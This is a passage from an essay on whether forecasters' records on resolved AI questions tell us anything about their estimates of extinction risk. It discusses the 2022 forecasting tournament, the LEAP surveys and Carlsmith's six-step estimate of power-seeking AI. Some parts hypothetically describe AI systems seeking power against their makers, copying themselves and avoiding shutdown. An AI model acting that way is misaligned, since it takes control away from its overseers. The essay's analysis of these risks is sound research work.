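Inconsistency is a better reason to distrust a single answer than to dismiss the person who gave it. If the general practitioners' estimates vary at random around a sensible figure, a hospital could remove much of the error by asking each doctor twice and averaging the answers. Where the inconsistency occurs also matters. Mellers and colleagues gave superforecasters a well-known problem about a woman whose mammogram is positive. She had a 1% chance of breast cancer before the test, which detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6% of women without cancer. The chance that she has cancer is just under 8%. Only 40% of the superforecasters got within a percentage point of this, compared with 18% of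 ordinary forecasters and 11% of students. An employer who rejected everyone who got it wrong would have turned away most of the superforecasters.

How well someone does on one test of good judgment is only a rough guide to how well they do on others. Mellers and colleagues found that the superforecasters were the best group, or tied for best, on every measure of consistency, discrimination and logical coherence. Among individuals, though, the correlations between these measures were only 0.08 to 0.39. Even rough guides can be useful when combining many people's opinions. Collins, Mandel and colleagues note in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* earlier findings that giving more weight to people whose estimates obey the rules of probability can make the pooled estimate more accurate.

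Some evidence suggests that comparisons with peers are lopsided in the same way as tests of consistency. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that proxy scores in the study of 175 forecasters were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than strong ones. This makes sense if most of the many ways to differ greatly from a sensible crowd are bad.

Passing a test of consistency should still make us a little more confident that a forecaster is competent. Suppose 20% of the people who offer forecasts about AI are competent, every competent person passes the test, and so do half of the others. Among 100 people, 20 competent and 40 incompetent ones will pass. Someone who passes then has a 33% chance of being competent, up from 20%, while someone who fails has none. If only 5% of the incompetent people passed, that 33% chance would be 83%. The test's value therefore depends on how many incompetent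 people pass it, and nobody can count them without another way of telling who is competent.

More tests would help if each one caught different people, but people who share a mistake can pass all of them. Astrologers who trained at the same school and use the same tables would give different forecasts for different birth dates and the same forecast when a date was repeated. They would agree with each other, and each could predict the others' median. A minister who used all three methods to choose an adviser could reject many careless candidates and still choose one of these astrologers.

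## Whether competence on AI questions that resolve carries over to those that do not

A minister choosing an adviser on the risk of extinction from AI could check how well the candidates forecast AI questions that have already resolved. Their scores would help her only if people who do well on those questions also judge extinction risk well, and nobody has the outcomes to test this. Researchers have approached the problem indirectly, by collecting short-run and long-run forecasts from the same people and by scoring old long-range forecasts that have since resolved.

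### The 2022 tournament

The figures of 3% and 0.38% for extinction from AI come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, biological risks or climate change. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the tournament's design in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

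Every participant gave probabilities of extinction and of lesser catastrophes by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered a random selection of shorter-run questions. Participants worked first alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and then in teams that mixed the two. Finally, each team reviewed what the other teams had said. At every stage, participants could revise their forecasts and had to explain them.

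The institute set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030. Because a bonus payable in 2100 would not motivate forecasters, it used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions, rewarding people for predicting what other forecasters would say. It also gave cash prizes to forecasters whose explanations their teammates found most useful.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI with the institute, gives these final medians, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

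| Risk from AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Four months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the groups. Their first private estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 6% for the AI experts and 0.5% for the superforecasters, so the experts' estimate went from twelve times the superforecasters' to eight times. Karger doesn't put much weight even on this small change, because people may have been reacting to the news. Many experts also dropped out before the end, 51% compared with 19% of superforecasters, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting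 Existential Risks"*.

Neither group was a random sample. According to the same comments, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong. The medians therefore describe the people who agreed to spend months on the subject, and other experts or superforecasters might have produced different medians.

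### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports the scores. Four of the questions were about how well AI systems would do on tests. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The fourth was whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened:

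| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. If the four results were independent, we could divide the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row and multiply the ratios, which gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved after 2022. If one surprise explains all of them, the odds are closer to those from a single row, between 2 and 4 to 1.

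In climate technology too, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but there it made them less accurate. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had forecast $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000. So the AI experts may have done better partly because specialists expect their own technology to advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI. The climate experts were different people, so this is only a possibility, but the AI results alone would not show it.

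Over all 38 questions, the most accurate group beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The typical participant still failed to beat either of two very simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still didn't beat the rule that trends continue.

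This is a problem for using the scores as evidence about transformative AI. People can extend a trend without knowing anything about AI, so matching that rule isn't much evidence of insight into it. People also had few chances on these questions to show that they could foresee a break in a trend, and a technology as disruptive as the industrial revolution would break many trends.

### What the missing correlation shows

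The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their views on long-run risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. The minister therefore cannot choose between 3% and 0.38% by finding the people with the best short-run accuracy and adopting their figure.

The institute could only compare forecasters' accuracy on resolved questions with their long-run opinions, because nobody knows how accurate anyone's long-run forecasts are. That comparison doesn't show that skill fails to carry over. Suppose the right figure for some risk is 1%. All the skilled forecasters say 1%, while half of the unskilled ones say 0.1% and the other half say 10%. Skill carries over perfectly here, yet the skilled forecasters' estimates rank no higher or lower on average than the unskilled forecasters' estimates. A better test would be whether accurate forecasters agree with each other more than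 inaccurate ones do, although people who share a mistake also agree.

A real correlation could also have been too small to detect. Suppose forecasters' underlying skill has a correlation of 0.25 with their estimates of risk, and scores on 38 questions are a rough measure of that skill, with a correlation of only 0.5. The correlation between scores and estimates would then be about 0.125. Among 169 people, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that large about one time in ten. The scores also mixed questions about AI with questions about hydrogen and nuclear weapons, so they may be an especially rough measure of skill at judging AI.

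Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret. If the least worried people had also been the most accurate, this might have been because they expect little to change and little had changed. They would then score well only until something changed a great deal.

Hadshar reports that people with higher reciprocal scores, meaning those who best predicted others' forecasts, gave lower estimates of risk. For extinction from AI by 2100, the top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% and the top fifth of experts gave 0.24%, though that fifth included only five experts. Hadshar adds that the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' views, and that the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts, so they may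 know each other well.

More worryingly, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people most concerned about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. We would expect this if people look for evidence that supports their views, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome. But the pattern also has an innocent explanation. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that an exponential curve is very hard to distinguish from a flat line near its start. People who expect the curve and people who expect the line could then sensibly agree about next year and disagree about 2100.

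### Looking for tests that come sooner

Groups that disagree about 2100 may also disagree about something that will happen sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such disagreements in April and May 2023, in a project described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together eleven people concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking to each other. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31.

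The concerned participants' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. (The definition covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years.) The institute doesn't think misunderstanding explains the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

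Participants also proposed "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's minds about the long-run risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer should narrow a typical pair's disagreement only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

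An example from the institute helps to explain why the expected change is so small. A concerned participant starts at 25% and thinks a crux has a 20% chance of turning out in the reassuring direction. If it does, she will drop to 6.2%. If it doesn't, she will rise to 29.7%. Her average estimate after learning the answer is

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%,

which is where she started, as it has to be if her probabilities are consistent. A big change of mind is possible, but she can't expect one, and the likelier answer moves her by less than five points. The sceptics were in a similar position with METR's tests. They said a positive finding would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%, but gave it only about a 1% chance.

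These results suggest a second obstacle to judging people by their short-run scores. Even if forecasters are equally skilled at every range, we might learn little about 2100 from the answers for 2030. Progress in many AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI, two of the subjects people argue about most, weren't strong cruxes for either side. These are the participants' opinions about what the evidence would show, and they may be wrong. Experts can keep looking for better questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and collected 75 candidate questions.

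The two sides agreed about more than their headline figures suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics put the chance of a severe outcome from AI in the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

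Some of the remaining disagreement was about how to reason. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps. The concerned group was more willing to rely on such arguments, and started from the extinction of large animals when humans arrived. Short-run questions rarely test either starting point.

### Long-range forecasts that have come due

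It would help to know how forecasts made decades ago turned out, but Luke Muehlhauser found in *How feasible is long-range forecasting* that little can be learned from past exercises, because many of the forecasts were too vague to score and forecasters seldom stated how confident they were.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Philip Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues, uses better data. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked a few dozen people to estimate the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

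Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than everyone else, with an average Brier score of 0.034 over the three periods, against 0.057 for the others (lower is better). The two groups were about equally well calibrated, and the specialists' advantage came mainly from telling likelier countries from less likely ones. When the specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they weren't just raising the alarm about every country.

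Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. They scored 0.097 and the others scored 0.092. As the forecasts reached further ahead, accuracy on borders also fell about two and a half times as fast.

Proliferation, the topic where specialists had an advantage in five-year forecasts, was also the one where they kept it in twenty-five-year forecasts. This is the best evidence that a competence can carry over to a longer range, but it is thin. Only 15 of the 47 sets of proliferation forecasts came from specialists, who spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and the period turned out to be fairly calm.

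Their results on nuclear war are closer to the problem with AI. In 1997, the proliferation specialists gave a lower chance than the others of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 10 years (5% against 13%) and within 25 years (11% against 18%). Nobody used one, so the specialists got better scores. But for the next hundred years, the specialists gave 40% and the others gave 42%. Because these figures were almost the same, knowing which group had the better record did not help in choosing a long-range figure. And if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have had the worse Brier score, 0.85 against 0.73.

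### More recent forecasts about AI

Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from the forecasting website Metaculus, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions a 2021 analysis that found weak, inconclusive evidence of a bias towards expecting progress too soon. The tournament participants of 2022 expected progress too late. A forecaster who lowered all her estimates of AI progress after reading the 2021 analysis would have become less accurate.

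Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts collected in August and September 2025 from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. One question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

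A score on this question could hide a large error about timing. Suppose the experts spread their 60% evenly over the fifteen years to 2040, giving each year a 4% chance. If a solution came in the first year, their forecast would still get a respectable Brier score of 0.16, because the score depends only on how likely they thought a solution was by 2040, not on when they expected it.

Some of the panel's questions are about what might cause transformative AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a set of questions about using AI to develop better AI, which some experts believe will lead to an explosion of capabilities. Someone who did well on these questions would have a track record on a factor that could determine when transformative AI arrives.

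One of LEAP's questions also shows that a prediction about forecasters can be mistaken for a prediction about the world. A critic pointed out in *A major flaw* (2025) that the panel had been predicting what share of its members would later describe AI progress to 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid, and that the Forecasting Research Institute had reported these shares as probabilities. A panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 30% of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 30% for "rapid" though she gives it no chance. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it then revised its report.

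LEAP can also show how people change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first repeat of a question from an earlier survey. Willingness to revise is a good sign in forecasters, but it doesn't measure how accurate their forecasts are.

### Does the skill carry over?

There is a good case that competence on AI questions that resolve carries over to those that do not, at least for the arrival of transformative AI. The habits that help someone forecast next year's test scores, such as looking up how often similar things have happened and revising in small steps, are just as useful for forecasting the next decade. Much of the relevant knowledge is also the same, because computing power, investment and better algorithms drive the scores and will help determine when AI transforms the economy. There is no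 sharp boundary between short-run and long-run questions either, so someone who forecasts AI well one year ahead presumably has some skill at two years, and so on. If transformative AI is only a few years away, some of the most important questions fall within the range at which forecasters already have records.

Karger hopes to build up to low-probability risks in a similar way. Rodriguez guessed in their interview that fewer than one American in a million dies of a bee or wasp sting. When Karger told her that lightning kills about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the right figure of about one in 50,000. Researchers could test people on questions like this, then on the risk of death by lightning fifty years from now, and then on risks with less and less historical data. If the same people kept doing well, we would have some reason to listen to them about AI.

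However, some skill can be lost at each step. Suppose the correlation between skill at one range and skill at the next is 0.8, and that nothing else connects them. After five steps, the correlation with the original skill is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so a good record at the first range is only weak evidence of skill at the last, even though each step looks safe.

The case against also treats a long-run forecast as a different kind of attempt. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* suggests that the tournament's long-range answers are more like an opinion poll than forecasts, because so many uncertain developments lie between now and the outcome. In Sosa's terms, the forecaster has left the situation in which she is competent, like a good driver who reaches sheet ice. She may also be doing a different task. Superforecasters earned their title on questions such as who would win a foreign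 election, where it is usually right to expect little change. To judge transformative AI, they have to recognise when that expectation fails. A good short-run record could then even count against them, since the habit that produced it is the one most likely to mislead them.

Very small probabilities add to the difficulty. Karger says that most of the evidence about forecasting comes from questions where the true chance is between 20% and 80%. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk that were six orders of magnitude lower when the institute asked for odds instead of a percentage. One of the institute's employees replied that superforecasters and experts would probably be less affected, but nobody had tested them. If the format changed their answers even tenfold, the change would exceed the difference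 between 3% and 0.38%.

The case for transfer is strongest for forecasts of what AI will be able to do over the next few years. It is weaker for forecasts of how quickly businesses and governments will respond, and weakest for forecasts of catastrophe, which depends on what very capable systems would try to do and whether anyone could stop them. We can learn little about either from test scores. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress in 2022 are therefore some reason to prefer their view of when powerful AI will arrive, but a much weaker reason to prefer their 3% risk estimate.

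### Building the judgment from parts

If no one has a record on the whole question, a forecaster could divide it into smaller questions and judge each of those. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes. He gave a probability to each of six steps, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

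| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some of those in use do seek power in unintended ways, and cause enormous damage | 65% |
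| 5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%.

This makes the estimate much easier to criticise. A reader who thinks the figure for step 3 is too low can change it and see how the result changes. But small errors multiply as well. If each of the six figures is a quarter higher than it should be, the product is 1.25⁶, or about 3.8, times too high, and the right answer is a little over 1%. Errors in different directions would partly cancel out, so the danger is a habit that biases every step in the same direction. Some people, for instance, are reluctant to call anything very likely. If the right figure for each of six steps were 90% and such a person said 70%, she would arrive at 12% instead of 53%.

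Forecasters' records bear mainly on the first step, whether such systems will be possible and affordable. Certainty that they will be would raise the estimate only from 5.1% to 7.9%. The tournament's participants thought the arrival of advanced AI mattered more than this. Hadshar reports that in a survey afterwards, the superforecasters who replied raised their median risk of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that human-level AI arrives by 2070. The experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure.

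Someone can estimate every part of a problem correctly and still get the total badly wrong by leaving a part out. Carlsmith's steps describe one route to catastrophe, so they leave out others, such as people using AI to make weapons. If a second, independent route also had a 5% chance, the total would be almost 10%, even if every figure in the table was right. The tournament's teams divided the subject differently, and discussed whether advanced AI would emerge suddenly and whether it could physically reach people in remote places. Estimating the total risk requires choosing among such lists, and no one has a record of doing that well.

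The later steps also require judgments about a world that doesn't exist yet. The 40% in step 5 is the chance that humanity permanently loses power, given that AI systems have already sought it and caused enormous damage. A forecaster might judge today's AI companies and regulators very well but have little idea how they would behave in those circumstances.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five figures by 15% is enough to double the product. The 40% in steps 3 and 5, for example, would become 46%, and hardly anyone could say from experience which of those two numbers is better.
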